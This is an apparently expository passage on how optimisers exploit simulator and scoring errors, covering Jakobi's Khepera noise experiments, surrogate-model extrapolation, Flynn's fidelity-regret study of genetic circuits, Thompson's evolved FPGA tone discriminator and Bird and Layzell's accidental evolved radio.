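Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, in *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), reported an early experiment of this kind. They used the Khepera, a cylindrical robot 5.8 cm across with two wheels and eight infrared sensors. They measured how its sensors and motors responded, fitted equations to the measurements and built a simulator from the equations. An evolutionary algorithm then designed small neural networks to control the robot in two tasks: moving around without hitting obstacles, and driving towards a lamp.

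For each task they did five runs with no noise in the simulator, five with noise at the level they had measured on the robot, and five with twice that much. This gave 30 winning controllers, which they loaded onto the real robot. They scored each one out of 10 for how well it behaved in simulation and for how closely the real behaviour matched the simulated one. The table gives the averages.

| Noise in simulator | Obstacles: quality | Obstacles: match | Lamp: quality | Lamp: match |
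|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Twice as much | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

Realistic noise gave the best match in both tasks. With the tasks pooled, there were ten controllers at each noise level, and the average marks were 5.9 for no noise, 7.9 for realistic noise and 6.1 for double noise. Realistic noise led no noise by about three standard errors and double noise by about two and a half, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference. Biased marking is harder to rule out, because the marks were subjective, the experimenters gave them, and the paper doesn't mention blinding.

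In a simulation without noise, one controller made the robot turn exactly 90 degrees at each wall, so it could circle the room forever. The real robot's turns varied in angle, so it drifted off the circuit and ran into things because its controller ignored the sensors on one side.

The other controller came from the simulator with double noise. It steered towards the lamp using two light sensors connected to the wheels as in Braitenberg's design. When the robot faced the lamp squarely, both sensor readings were just below the level needed to move it forwards. In the simulator, random noise kept pushing both readings above that level, so the robot advanced. With half as much noise, the real robot jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the rear wall. The experimenters gave the controller 7 out of 10 for its behaviour in simulation and 2 for how closely the real robot's behaviour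 matched it.

The second case suggests that adding plenty of noise is not a reliable safeguard, because excess noise is itself a simulator error that a search can come to depend on. The form of the noise also matters. Meeden (1998), in *Bridging The Gap Between Robot Simulations And Reality*, found that groups of real sensors sometimes err together, whereas simulators usually gave each sensor independent noise. Including this correlation in the noise model improved the transfer to the robot.

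Jakobi and colleagues were cautious about generalizing their result. The Khepera has very accurate motors, and they thought it was probably far easier to simulate than most robots. Even with the Khepera, they had trouble with interference between the infrared and visible-light modes of its sensors.

### Making the simulator's errors unreliable

The jittering controller could rely on the extra noise because the noise was there in every trial. In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, Jakobi (1997) proposed a way to prevent this. The engineer lists the few interactions between robot and surroundings that the task needs, and models those roughly. Everything else in the simulator is an artefact. The engineer then varies the artefacts randomly between trials, enough that a controller can't rely on them, and varies the listed interactions slightly, so that the controller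 has to tolerate small errors in them. Each controller's score is its average over several trials.

Suppose one controller relies on a simulator artefact, scoring 100 when it is present and 20 when it is absent, while another ignores the artefact and always scores 80. If the artefact is present in every trial, the first controller wins. If it is present in half the trials, the first controller averages 60 and loses. The two tie when it is present in three quarters of the trials, so the engineer has to remove or change it in more than a quarter of them for the second controller to win. These scores are invented, but they show why variation between trials works when steady noise within each trial may not.

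For the first test, a Khepera had to drive down a corridor, pass a lamp on one side, and turn towards that side when it reached a T-junction. Jakobi's simulator used two straight corridors instead of a T-junction. It moved the robot down one and then placed it in the middle of the other, facing the wall. The simulated sensors gave high, low or random readings, depending on the trial, near where the real junction would have been. The simulated corridors were between 13 and 23 cm wide. The simulator took about 300 lines of code and two small tables of numbers. A search equivalent to more than 17 months of real trials ran in about four hours.

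Jakobi loaded one typical winning controller onto the robot and ran it 60 times, in corridors 11, 18 and 23 cm wide. The robot turned the right way every time, even in the narrowest corridor, which was outside the simulated range.

The second test used a much worse machine, with a slightly warped mirror and loose drive belts. Its camera hung from an overhead frame and had to approach a triangle while ignoring a square, under disco lights. One controller succeeded in 195 of 200 trials. Jakobi was blocking the lights during one of the five failures, and three others began from the same starting position.

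These are strong results for the two controllers, but 60 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 5 percent, and testing one controller per robot gives little idea of how often the method produces a good one. Jakobi also describes the method's drawbacks. Finding all the artefacts is the hardest part, since many are subtle by-products of programming. With too much variation, the search finds nothing; the type of neural network used in earlier work on the camera robot failed run after run, and Jakobi had to replace it. The method also excludes useful physical effects that nobody listed. Jakobi contrasts this with Thompson's experiment, which evolved a circuit on a real chip.

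### Using a few real trials during the search

Jakobi tested the real robots only after the search had finished, whereas Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux used real trials to guide it. In *The Transferability Approach* (2013), they argued that high scores in simulation often come from badly modelled effects, so performance in simulation and transfer to reality tend to conflict. They therefore gave the search two objectives, the simulated score and a prediction of how far the robot's real behaviour would depart from its simulated behaviour.

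To make this prediction, the team ran a few selected controllers on the robot during the search, measured the difference between real and simulated behaviour, and interpolated to estimate the difference for untested controllers. They tested the method on navigation with a small wheeled robot and on walking with a four-legged robot that had eight motorised joints. In both cases, about ten physical experiments were enough to find controllers that performed well and transferred well.

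Many engineering projects could run ten trials. However, the method assumes that similar behaviours have similar simulation errors, which would fail for a fault like Feldt's overflow, where the force is correct up to a limit and then drops to zero. It also steers the search away from any design that the simulator models inaccurately, including designs that would perform better in reality than in simulation.

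### Learned models and the edge of the data

Engineers often replace a slow simulator or experiment with a surrogate model, a faster approximation fitted to known results. A surrogate can be very accurate and still mislead a search. For example, a wing's lift coefficient might rise by 0.1 per degree of tilt up to 1.5 at 15 degrees, where the airflow separates, and then fall steadily to 1.0 at 30 degrees. These round numbers are invented, but real wings stall in roughly this way.

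Suppose all the wind-tunnel data come from angles up to 10 degrees. A straight line fits them perfectly and would also pass any held-out test in the same range. If the optimiser may choose angles up to 30 degrees, it picks 30, with a predicted lift of 3.0 and a true lift of 1.0. For any surrogate,

predicted score = true score + error

and the optimiser maximises the sum. Where the data are dense the error is small, so a large predicted gain is more likely to come from somewhere the data do not reach.

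Dharna and colleagues describe a case in which a neural network served as the simulator. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained it to predict what happens next in the video game *Doom*, then trained a controller entirely inside the predicted game. The controller had to avoid fireballs. In early experiments it found a way of moving that stopped the predicted monsters from ever firing and made fireballs fade as they began to form. Moving this way has no such effect in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explained that a controller of this kind tends to visit situations outside the training data, where the model is wrong. The controller also had access to the model's internal state, which gave it more information than a player of the real game would have.

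The usual response is to penalise designs far from the data. In the wing example, the engineer could subtract a fixed amount from the predicted lift for every degree above 10. If the penalty is 0.05 per degree, predicted lift still rises faster than the penalty, and the optimiser still picks 30 degrees. With a penalty of 0.15, it picks 10 degrees, where the lift is 1.0. That is safe but gives up a third of the lift available at 15 degrees.

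Conservative objective models, which Brandon Trabucco and colleagues proposed in 2021, build a similar caution into the fitting of the surrogate. Besides reducing its error on known designs, the training minimises the term

α × (average prediction for designs the optimiser would move to − average prediction for known designs)

This lowers the model's predictions in the regions where an optimiser would search for high scores. The constant α controls how conservative the predictions are. The engineer cannot determine the right α from data on known designs alone, because it depends on how wrong the model is about other designs.

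A real test supplies that information. If the engineer tests the wing at 30 degrees, measures 1.0 and fits a parabola through zero and the results at 10 and 30 degrees, the new predicted optimum is 20 degrees, with a lift of 1.33, which is also the true value there. One test has led to a design with a third more lift than the cautious choice. But because the next test, at 20 degrees, would match the prediction exactly, the engineer might stop there even though 15 degrees is better.

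### Fidelity regret in genetic circuits

In *Fidelity Regret*, Flynn (2026) measured how much an engineer loses by letting a simulator that needs little computation choose the design. The designs were genetic circuits, sets of genes whose products switch one another on and off so that a living cell computes a logical function. A designer fixes the wiring and picks gates for it from a library of measured ones. A program can check that the wiring computes the right function, but every valid choice of gates passes that check, so a simulator has to rank them.

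Fidelity regret is defined as

regret = (best reference score of any design) − (reference score of the design that the cheap simulator ranks first)

The reference is a more detailed model that usually takes more computation. Normalised regret is the regret divided by the difference between the best and worst reference scores, so it ranges from 0 to 1. If the reference scores of four designs are 2, 7, 8 and 1, and the less detailed simulator ranks the first highest, the regret is 8 − 2 = 6 and the normalised regret is 6/7, or about 0.86.

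Flynn scored 21,362 designs from five gate libraries covering three organisms. The fast simulator calculated the average steady output of each gate. The references assessed signal quality in individual cells, the circuit's burden on cell growth, and how quickly the circuit responded. In this part, the program scored every design in the set, so it found the exact optimum without a search.

Across 72 combinations of library, circuit and reference, normalised regret averaged 0.369. It was at least 0.5 in 25 combinations and zero in only six. Regret depended heavily on the reference, with a median of 0.195 for signal quality in individual cells and 0.467 for growth burden. Judged by growth burden, the design that the low-compute simulator ranked first was typically at the 55th percentile, barely better than the 50th expected from a random choice.

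The low-compute simulator does poorly on growth burden because it does not model burden at all. Much of this regret is therefore closer to objective misspecification than to faulty physics, and Flynn acknowledges that the measure combines the two. Engineers can still use the measure before a search to check whether a simulator is safe to rely on for a given purpose.

Flynn also tested whether searches would reach the bad designs. In one experiment, language models proposed circuits and received the simulator's score as feedback. Flynn judged the same proposals by two references, growth burden and how well the on and off signals separate. Under growth burden, where exact enumeration had found a regret of 0.771, more searching raised the observed regret from 0.558 to 0.674. Under signal separation, where enumeration had found no regret, more searching lowered it from 0.313 to 0.199. Since the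 proposals were identical, the difference must come from the mismatch between simulator and reference, so longer searching is not harmful in itself. In a comparison of two Anthropic models, the stronger, Opus 4.5, found the simulator's exact optimum in 86.4 percent of runs and Haiku 4.5 in 60 percent. Opus's designs had a regret 0.053 higher, though the 95 percent interval runs from 0.001 to 0.105.

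The most important limit is that the reference is also a model. It combines laboratory measurements of single gates into a prediction for the whole circuit, and nobody built the circuits to check, so the study measures the gap between two simulators. The individual figures are also unreliable, because the main calculation tried each choice of gates in only one order. Flynn rechecked eight cases, allowing every order. All eight kept some regret, but the average change was 0.273, enough to change the conclusion about a particular library. In the worst case, regret fell from 0.9994 to 0.123.

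### Remedies at equal cost

Flynn compared several remedies on the same computing budget, roughly 2,100 runs of the fast simulator. One run of the growth-burden model uses about as much computing as two of those runs, and one run of the single-cell model about as much as 67. Flynn scored each remedy by the share of the avoidable loss it recovered. A score of zero means a design as good as the one the fast simulator ranked highest, one means the best design under the reference, and a negative score means a design worse than that top-ranked one.

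More accurate simulators worked very well when the budget allowed enough evaluations. For a yeast library, searching with the growth-burden model alone recovered 0.944, against 0.007 for the fast simulator. With the single-cell model, the budget allowed only about 32 evaluations, so the search barely began and recovered −2.168, worse than the fast simulator's −0.720. In an *E. coli* library, the slow model did better, recovering 0.433 against 0.155 for the fast one. An engineer therefore can't assume that the more accurate simulator gives the better design, because it may leave too little time to search.

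Flynn tested scores that penalise uncertainty. They used an ensemble of eight versions of the simplified simulator with different parameters, and marked a design down if some versions rated it poorly. These scores did worse than the simplified simulator's unpenalised score in three of four comparisons. In a separate check of 608 selections, the cautious choice reduced regret in 61, increased it in 137 and left it unchanged in 410. Disagreement within the ensemble had almost no correlation (0.094) with the actual loss. A shared omission could explain this, since eight simulators that all leave out growth burden will give similar ratings to a circuit that cripples the cell. The result counts against using disagreement as a warning of missing physics. It is much weaker evidence against conservative objective models, which lower their predictions away from the data whether or not several models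 disagree.

Flynn also trained a model to predict the difference between the fast score and the reference score, and added the prediction to the fast score. This correction recovered 0.770 for growth burden in the yeast library, but −0.479 in the *E. coli* library. For the single-cell model, it explained between 52 and 97 percent of the variation on randomly chosen designs, but a median of only 21 percent on designs the optimisers returned. The correction is itself a surrogate and, like the straight line for the wing, it was least accurate in the region the search reached.

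The simplest and most dependable remedy was to rescore the fast simulator's top designs with the reference model and pick the best. Flynn used 34 percent of the budget for rescoring. Excess regret averaged 0.016 over 360 combinations, compared with 0.305 for the fast simulator alone and 0.034 for the reference model alone. Rescoring beat the fast simulator in 330 combinations but strictly beat the reference model in only 161. Flynn chose the 34 percent share using the same data, so a new library might need a different share.

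Rescoring can help only if the fast simulator's top-scoring designs include at least one good one. For genetic circuits they usually did. In Sims's first swimming simulator, the top hundred creatures could all have been twitchers, and even the best of them would have been useless. Punch's physicists would have had a list of structures with overlapping atoms. When every leading design depends on the same fault, the engineer has to correct the simulator and search again, and the second carbon search shows that one correction may not be enough.

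## Thompson's experiment with a circuit evolved on a real chip

In the mid-1990s, Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit at the University of Sussex by testing every candidate on a real chip, which avoided simulator errors. The circuit became the best-known example of physical exploitation. Thompson's paper gives the settings, the scoring formula and enough measurements to check most later stories about the circuit.

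### The chip and the task

The chip was a Xilinx XC6216, an FPGA with 4,096 logic cells in a 64 by 64 grid. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of it. Each cell could compute a simple logical function of signals from its four neighbours and send out the result, or one of the incoming signals, on any side. Each cell had 18 configuration bits, so the corner had 1,800, which allows about 10⁵⁴² different configurations. None of these could damage the chip, so the search could load any string of bits.

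The circuit had one input and one output. It received a square wave, a voltage that alternates between two levels, at either 1 kHz or 10 kHz (1,000 or 10,000 cycles per second). The output was supposed to stay at 5 volts for one frequency and 0 volts for the other.

A digital designer would count the ticks of a clock between one rise of the wave and the next. Thompson supplied no clock, and no external resistors or capacitors that could serve as a timer. That left only the cells, each of which passes on a signal in less than 5 nanoseconds. A signal would run through a chain of all 100 cells in under 500 nanoseconds, but even at 10 kHz the input stays high for 50,000 nanoseconds at a time. According to Thompson, many people thought the task was impossible.

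The search began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. In each generation the program copied the best string unchanged and produced 49 others from parents chosen by rank. It combined two parents 70 percent of the time and then flipped an average of 2.7 bits per string. To test a string, the program reset the chip, loaded the bits and played ten half-second bursts in random order, five of each tone.

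Each trial therefore took five seconds. Testing 50 candidates in each of 5,000 generations took 250,000 trials, or 1.25 million seconds, which is just over two weeks. Thompson reports that the whole run took two to three weeks, during which he worked on another project.

### The score and its two odd constants

During each burst, an analogue integrator (a circuit that adds up a voltage over time) measured the output. If iₜ is its reading for burst t, the score was

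score = (1/10) × | k₁ × (sum of iₜ over the 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ × (sum of iₜ over the 10 kHz bursts) |

with k₁ = 1/30730.746 and k₂ = 1/30527.973, as Thompson gives them. The formula rewards a large difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. Because of the absolute value, it doesn't matter which tone produces the high voltage. The factor of 1/10 has no effect on which circuit wins.

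The constants prevent a useless circuit from scoring. If a circuit connects its input straight to its output, the output is high half the time for both tones, so the circuit should score zero. But the integrator responded slightly differently to the two frequencies. Judging by the constants, it read about 30,731 for a copied 1 kHz burst and 30,528 for a copied 10 kHz burst, a difference of 0.7 percent. When Thompson set both constants to 1, copying the input reliably produced a small score, and the search never got beyond it. Dividing each sum by the reading for a copied wave brought that score to zero. This was an evaluator exploit that arose from a fault in the measuring instrument, with no simulator involved.

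The correction gives a small score to a circuit that always puts out 5 volts. Such a circuit produces the same reading for both tones, but dividing that reading by two different constants leaves a difference of about 0.7 percent of the maximum score. The best circuit in the first generation did put out a constant 5 volts. Thompson attributes its tiny score to noise, though the constants would also have contributed. This side effect did no harm, because any circuit that could tell the tones apart scored far more.

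Earlier experiments failed using a cruder test, which only registered whether the output was above or below the threshold between a logical 0 and a logical 1. If an early circuit puts out 4.0 volts for both tones, and a mutation lowers one of them to 3.9 (invented figures), the integrator registers the difference but the threshold test does not, so a search using the threshold test cannot favor the mutated circuit. However, the finer score also rewards any physical effect that shifts the average voltage by a tenth of a volt, whether or not the effect belongs in a digital circuit.

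### Five thousand generations

An oscilloscope, which plots voltage against time, was connected to the output throughout the run. The table describes the best circuit at several points.

| Generation | Output for 1 kHz | Output for 10 kHz |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Steady 5 V | Steady 5 V |
| 220 | Copy of the input, with a fast ripple on the high parts | The same |
| 650 | High, with occasional dips | Roughly a copy of the input |
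| 1,100 | Almost steady 5 V | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,400 | Mostly high, with strange waveforms | Mostly low, with strange waveforms |
| 2,800 | Low | High, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | Low, with rare spikes | High, with rare spikes |
| 4,100 | Steady 0 V | Steady 5 V |

The circuit could score higher at generation 1,400 than at generation 1,100, despite losing its tidy output for the 1 kHz tone, because the formula rewards the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. A circuit that outputs a steady 5 volts for one tone and copies the wave of the other, averaging 2.5 volts, earns half the maximum score. An untidy circuit that averages 4 volts for one tone and 1 volt for the other earns 60 percent. By generation 2,800 the outputs for the two tones had also swapped, which did not affect the score because the formula uses the absolute value of the difference.

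Thompson writes that the waveforms at generation 2,550 would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". A logic gate is a small group of transistors that amplifies its input so strongly that the output normally swings all the way to one extreme, but the swing takes time. In a circuit with many feedback loops and no clock to synchronize its cells, the intermediate voltages can affect what happens next.

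After generation 4,100, the behaviour of the best circuit did not visibly change. Thompson took the best circuit of generation 5,000 as the final one and judged it perfect by eye, using an oscilloscope. It switched between steady levels without perceptible delay when the tone changed.

### Which cells did the work

Thompson first traced every path that could lead to the output and removed everything else. He assumed that every input to a cell might matter, even if the cell's logical function ignored it, because nobody knew how the cells behaved in unclocked loops. About half of the circuit remained.

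In the next, more direct test, a program picked a cell at random, clamped its function to a constant 0 or 1, and scored the circuit again. If the score fell, the program released the cell; otherwise it left the clamp on and tried another. The trials were longer than those in the search, to detect smaller losses. Even so, clamping any one of several cells in the top left corner had no detectable effect, though clamping all of them did. To decide whether these cells could stay clamped, Thompson watched the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time, looking for stray spikes. This left a working core of 32 cells.

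Some cells in the core, shaded grey in Thompson's diagram, had no connected path to the output. Clamping a grey cell in the top left corner caused only unwanted pulses or a short delay before the output changed, but clamping the one at the bottom right degraded the circuit severely. Two working connections also ran through that cell, but the clamp left them in place and changed only the output of the cell's own function, which no other cell used.

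Thompson concluded that the grey cells must influence their immediate neighbours by some route other than the normal wires, and suggested the shared power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. The 1996 experiment didn't test either possibility.

The score did not reward small circuits. Thompson tentatively suggested that the core was small because circuits that tolerate mutation leave more working descendants. With an average of 2.7 random flips per string, about 42 percent of mutated copies would leave a 32-cell core untouched, compared with 7 percent if all 100 cells mattered. This estimate assumes that every bit in a core cell matters and leaves out the mixing of parents. A smaller core would thus tend to spread through the population even if it performed no better.

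### What later analysis explained

The original paper does not explain how the circuit measured time. In the magazine article *Creatures from primordial silicon*, Davidson (1997) reports that Thompson believed the feedback loops produced delayed copies of the signal, which interfered with the original. "I don't have the faintest idea how it works," Thompson added. The question was hard to answer because test equipment can reach only a small region of an FPGA. That was one reason for building a separate research board, which Layzell (1998) describes in *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'*.

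Thompson and Paul Layzell, a colleague at Sussex, then studied the tone circuit. They first drew it as if every cell were an ordinary logic gate. In this drawing, nearly all the gates would settle to fixed values within 20 nanoseconds of the input going high and stay there until it fell again. The rest, a small loop that held the output, did not change either.

Measurements confirmed that the circuit was inactive while the input was high. Power consumption dropped to its idle level, and signals that Thompson and Layzell routed out of the chip showed no activity. They also built a detector on the chip for pulses too short to see from outside, and it registered none.

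Yet the circuit responded to the length of the high part of the wave. After a single short pulse of 50 microseconds the output went high, and after a single long one of 500 microseconds it went low, in each case settling within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse. The circuit must have kept some trace of the pulse's length, even though its gates had been static for almost the whole time. That rules out Thompson's earlier idea of interfering copies, at least as an explanation of how the circuit timed a pulse.

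Thompson and Layzell could not reproduce the timing in a simulation or in a copy of the circuit built from separate chips. They ruled out several causes, including circulating pulses and heat generated by the circuit itself. Their best guess was that an unintended capacitance somewhere in the FPGA slowly charged or discharged during the pulse. Once the input fell, one part of the circuit began to oscillate from a slightly different starting state, and the rest converted the difference into a steady output. They understood this later stage well and could simulate it.

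Their work also partly explained the grey cells. All of them lay on or beside the paths that carried the oscillating signal to the rest of the circuit, where small delays mattered a great deal. Changing those delays in simulation had an effect similar to clamping the grey cells, so the cells apparently fine-tuned the delays.

Thompson and Layzell also looked back through the run for the first circuit that responded to frequency. It differed from its immediate predecessor only in details such as the source of an input that a cell's function did not use. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams, so an engineer who reviewed only the logic would have missed the change that made the later one respond to frequency.

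Even this partial explanation helped in assessing the circuit's reliability. Some electronic circuits run normally for a long time and then change their behaviour without any outside cause, which a five-second trial would almost never reveal. Thompson and Layzell judged such a failure highly unlikely in this circuit because each high half of the wave returned it to the same fixed logical state.

### Heat, cold and another part of the chip

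During the search, the chip's case stayed within about 5 degrees of 31.2 °C. At that temperature, the final circuit gave a steady 5 volts for any frequency above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for any below 1.6 kHz. From 1.6 to 4.5 kHz, the output flickered between the two levels. The test tones were well outside that range, so the circuit had some margin for error.

Thompson then put a 60-watt light bulb near the chip, which raised the temperature to 43.0 °C. The output for the 10 kHz tone now occasionally dropped to 0 volts for a brief time. The twelve degrees of warming had more than doubled the frequency needed for a steady high output. To cool the chip, he opened all the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. At 23.5 °C, the output for the 1 kHz tone occasionally pulsed high.

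The circuit performed worse at both temperature extremes, but it still distinguished the tones most of the time. Its only measure of time was the physical behaviour of its components, and resistance, capacitance and delay all change with temperature. Thompson argues that nobody could reasonably expect it to work perfectly outside the 10-degree range in which it evolved. That is fair, but a manufacturer would usually need a circuit to work over a wider range. Davidson puts the usual range for a microprocessor at −20 to 80 °C.

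To test how much the circuit depended on one piece of silicon, Thompson loaded the whole final population into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The circuit that had been best lost about 7 percent of its score, as it would if its output were wrong 7 percent of the time on one of the tones. Another circuit came within 0.1 percent of perfect in the new region. After 100 more generations, or about seven hours of trials, the search had recovered perfect performance. When Thompson moved the new population back to the original region, its best circuit also did worse, but a different one worked perfectly.

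The 50 candidates in the population were closely related, and some of the small differences between them suited the new region. Anyone who kept them all could therefore retest them to find a circuit better suited to that region. An engineer who had kept only the winner would have had one circuit that no longer worked properly.

### What happened on other chips

Moving the circuit to another region of the same chip is a mild test, because both regions are on the same piece of silicon and share a power supply. Manufacturing depends on how the circuit behaves on other XC6216 chips. The 1996 paper suggests that the circuit would probably fail on another chip but reports no such test. The paper describes a plan for later experiments to score every candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. In late 1997, Davidson reported that a multi-chip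 test was still planned, now with five chips.

In the later work, Thompson and Layzell report that the circuit performed worse when they loaded it onto a nominally identical chip that had not been used in the search. They give no figure for the loss and do not say how many chips they tried. Their report is a primary source for the claim that the circuit did worse on another chip, but the stronger claim that it would not work on any other chip has no primary source.

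Retellings have been less careful. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007), a popular account, says that the final program "did not work reliably" on other FPGAs of the same type. This roughly matches the later report, but the article presents it as part of the original experiment. Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021) is closer to the paper, describing the loss of performance on other chips as Thompson's prediction.

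Retellings have changed the account of the grey cells more. Davidson counted 32 essential cells and "a further five" with no connection to the output, and reported that the circuit stopped working when Thompson disconnected them. Damn Interesting gives a total of 37, apparently by adding the two numbers, and states that disabling any one of the five left the circuit unable to tell the tones apart. Thompson's total is 32, and only one grey cell had a severe effect. Damn Interesting also calls magnetic fields the most likely explanation. The original paper gave electromagnetic coupling as one of two possibilities, and the later analysis points to signal delays but does not establish what physical effect changes them.

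A few errors concern the run itself. Damn Interesting describes a chip with 100 cells, but Thompson used a corner of a much larger one. It also reports that the success rate passed 50 percent by generation 1,400, but Thompson measured voltages and did not record a success rate. Guessing between the two tones would be right about 50 percent of the time.

The circuit's efficiency is harder to judge because Thompson's paper includes no conventional circuit for comparison. According to Davidson, the circuit had fewer than a tenth of the components a human designer would have used, but this is an estimate. Thompson claims only that it used significantly less silicon than a human designer would need, and adds that "such assertions are always open to attack from genius designers".

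Lehman and colleagues observe that stories of this kind usually pass between researchers by word of mouth, which is prone to error. Thompson's experiment, however, was described in a detailed paper from the beginning. The errors in retellings consistently make the circuit seem stranger and more fragile than the one Thompson measured.

### Are the design rules worth keeping?

The paper on the tone circuit expands on Thompson's earlier argument for dropping the usual design constraints. To design the same circuit on paper, an engineer would have to solve equations for the electrical and electromagnetic interactions between every piece of metal, oxide and silicon in it. Nobody can do that, so designers break the system into parts small enough to understand, restrict how the parts may interact, and repeat the process at higher levels.

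Others had already built circuits without such restrictions. Thompson cites Grey Walter's robot "tortoises" of 1949, which produced complicated behaviour from a few valves and relays, and Carver Mead's work on chips that exploit the natural behaviour of silicon. Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum (1999) proposed three hypotheses in *Explorations in design space*. The first two are that conventional methods never consider most possible circuits, and that evolutionary algorithms can explore some of the neglected regions, where better designs may exist.

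The tone circuit supports these two, as far as one example can. It did a job that experienced people thought impossible with those parts, by relying on an effect that no designer would have been allowed to use. Whether it counts as a better design depends on what one wants besides a small number of cells.

The rules also make a circuit portable. Suppose a signal passes through ten cells, and the manufacturer guarantees that no cell takes longer than 5 nanoseconds. If the clock ticks every 60 nanoseconds, the signal always arrives in time, whether the cells on a particular chip take 3 nanoseconds or 4.9, and even if they slow down a little on a hot day. One calculation covers every chip that meets the guarantee. The evolved circuit depends on the actual delays, which the guarantee doesn't specify, so engineers have to test it again on each new chip and at each new temperature.

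People raised this objection early. Davidson quotes Inman Harvey, who led the research centre at Sussex where Thompson worked, asking how acceptable a safety-critical component would be if nobody knew how it worked. Pierre Marchal, a Swiss researcher in computer architecture, replied that nobody tests every possibility inside a conventional microprocessor either, and noted that Intel's Pentium had existed for a year before anyone discovered its bug. Both thought that thorough testing could make up for a lack of understanding. Marchal's comparison overlooks that an engineer who finds a fault in a clocked chip can usually trace it to a particular block of logic, and that every copy has the same fault. Elektor is sceptical and calls a circuit that no human can fully understand hard or even impossible to verify completely.

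Thompson accepted that the outstanding problem with the method was that circuits became tailored to the exact conditions of the search. He proposed testing candidates under a wider range of conditions, so that those that relied on one chip or one temperature would score badly. He thought this could work but was not certain, since no search can include every combination of chip, temperature and voltage.

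The measurements are somewhat encouraging. The original winning circuit kept about 93 percent of its score in a new region of the chip, and on another chip it performed worse but apparently did not fail completely. If the unexplained timing effect were specific to one patch of silicon, the circuit should have failed completely when Thompson moved it. More likely, the effect is common to chips of this type, and only the finely adjusted delays did not carry over.

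## Other hardware experiments: circuits that used their surroundings, and attempts to make them robust

The unexplained timing effect in Thompson's tone circuit lay somewhere inside the chip. In later experiments at Sussex, evolved circuits also depended on things outside the circuit, including a measuring instrument and radio waves from computers in the room.

Most of these cases come from Layzell's evolvable motherboard, a research board with a triangular grid of about 1,500 electronic switches. The experimenter plugs in transistors or other components, and the computer connects them by opening and closing switches. Layzell puts the number of possible circuits at 10⁴²⁰. A closed switch has a resistance of at least 50 ohms and a little capacitance, so the wiring can also influence what a circuit does.

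### A radio in place of an oscillator

An oscillator is a circuit whose output voltage rises and falls at a steady rate. Designers usually set the rate with a resistor and a capacitor. Slow oscillation needs a large capacitor, which is hard to fit on a chip. Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes an attempt to make a 25 kHz oscillator without one, using ten transistors.

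Transistors oscillate only if the voltages at several points are just right, and random wiring hardly ever achieves this. Preliminary runs that rewarded only genuine oscillation confirmed the difficulty. Layzell therefore gave credit for the amplitude of the output as well, even if the output was only noise, to get the search started. The score was

score = a + k × (fₘᵢₙ / fₘₐₓ) × (25,000 − |25,000 − f|)

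when f was above 60 Hz, and simply a otherwise. Here a and f are the average amplitude and frequency over 20 readings, taken 100 microseconds apart, so the whole measurement lasted 2 milliseconds. The ratio of the lowest frequency reading to the highest rewards a steady output. The constant k converts frequency into volts, with 3 volts for 25 kHz. The 60 Hz limit prevented a circuit from earning frequency credit for the 50 Hz hum of the British mains. The experimenters had therefore thought about interference, and had excluded the kind they expected.

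Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1 percent of the target frequency and with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Bird and Layzell call them the first intrinsically evolved oscillators to reach their target frequencies. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed weak signals of 10 to 50 millivolts whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. These circuits were apparently amplifying radio signals from nearby PCs, and those signals stayed steady long enough for the circuits to pass a 2-millisecond test.

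The table applies the formula to four invented outputs, assuming that amplitude counts in volts.

| Output | Amplitude (mV) | Average frequency (kHz) | Lowest ÷ highest frequency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplified noise | 50 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Genuine but slow oscillator | 100 | 5 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Amplified radio signal | 30 | 24 | 0.95 | 2.77 |
| Oscillator on target | 100 | 25 | 0.99 | 3.07 |

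The radio scores four times as much as the slow oscillator, so a search that had found both would soon drop the oscillator, even though it could have developed into the intended circuit. The credit for amplitude also made the radio easier to find, because a circuit that amplifies whatever reaches its input scores higher than a silent one and can then improve by picking up a steadier signal.

A radio needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The board's copper tracks served as the aerial and led to an open switch with an impedance of at least 100 million ohms. If the signal reached the input through a coupling equivalent to 1 million ohms, an input of 10,000 ohms would receive about 1 percent of the signal voltage, while one of 100 million ohms would receive 99 percent. Bird and Layzell had separate evidence of the high impedance. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate,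 the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand close to the board, stayed up while the person remained there, and fell if the person was earthed.

They report no trial with the computers switched off or the board in a shielded box, which would have tested the explanation most directly. It is still the most likely explanation, given the weak, drifting signals and the effect of a hand.

The case belongs to two classes of unintended solution. It is objective misspecification because the formula, though applied as written to correct frequency measurements, rewarded a steady 25 kHz output without requiring the circuit to generate the signal itself. It is also physical exploitation because the circuit got its signal from tracks, open switches and radio waves, none of which the experimenters had meant to offer as components.

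The two faults need different repairs. A shielded box would have blocked the radio signals but left the scoring formula unchanged. The formula could have given no credit for frequency to any output below 100 millivolts, the minimum for a successful run. The signals of 10 to 50 millivolts would then have failed, though a radio with more amplification might have passed. Sampling for 20 milliseconds instead of 2 would have exposed more of the fluctuation. But each circuit also needed 5 milliseconds to settle, so a trial would have taken 25 milliseconds instead of 7, and the search would have tried fewer than a third as many circuits in the same time.

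### Sensors that nobody specified

Bird and Layzell were studying how new sense organs evolve, and the radio was a success for that purpose. They compare it to the small bones of the mammalian ear, which began as gill supports in fish and later became part of the jaw. They know of only one earlier device, a chemical one, that acquired a sensor in a comparable way.

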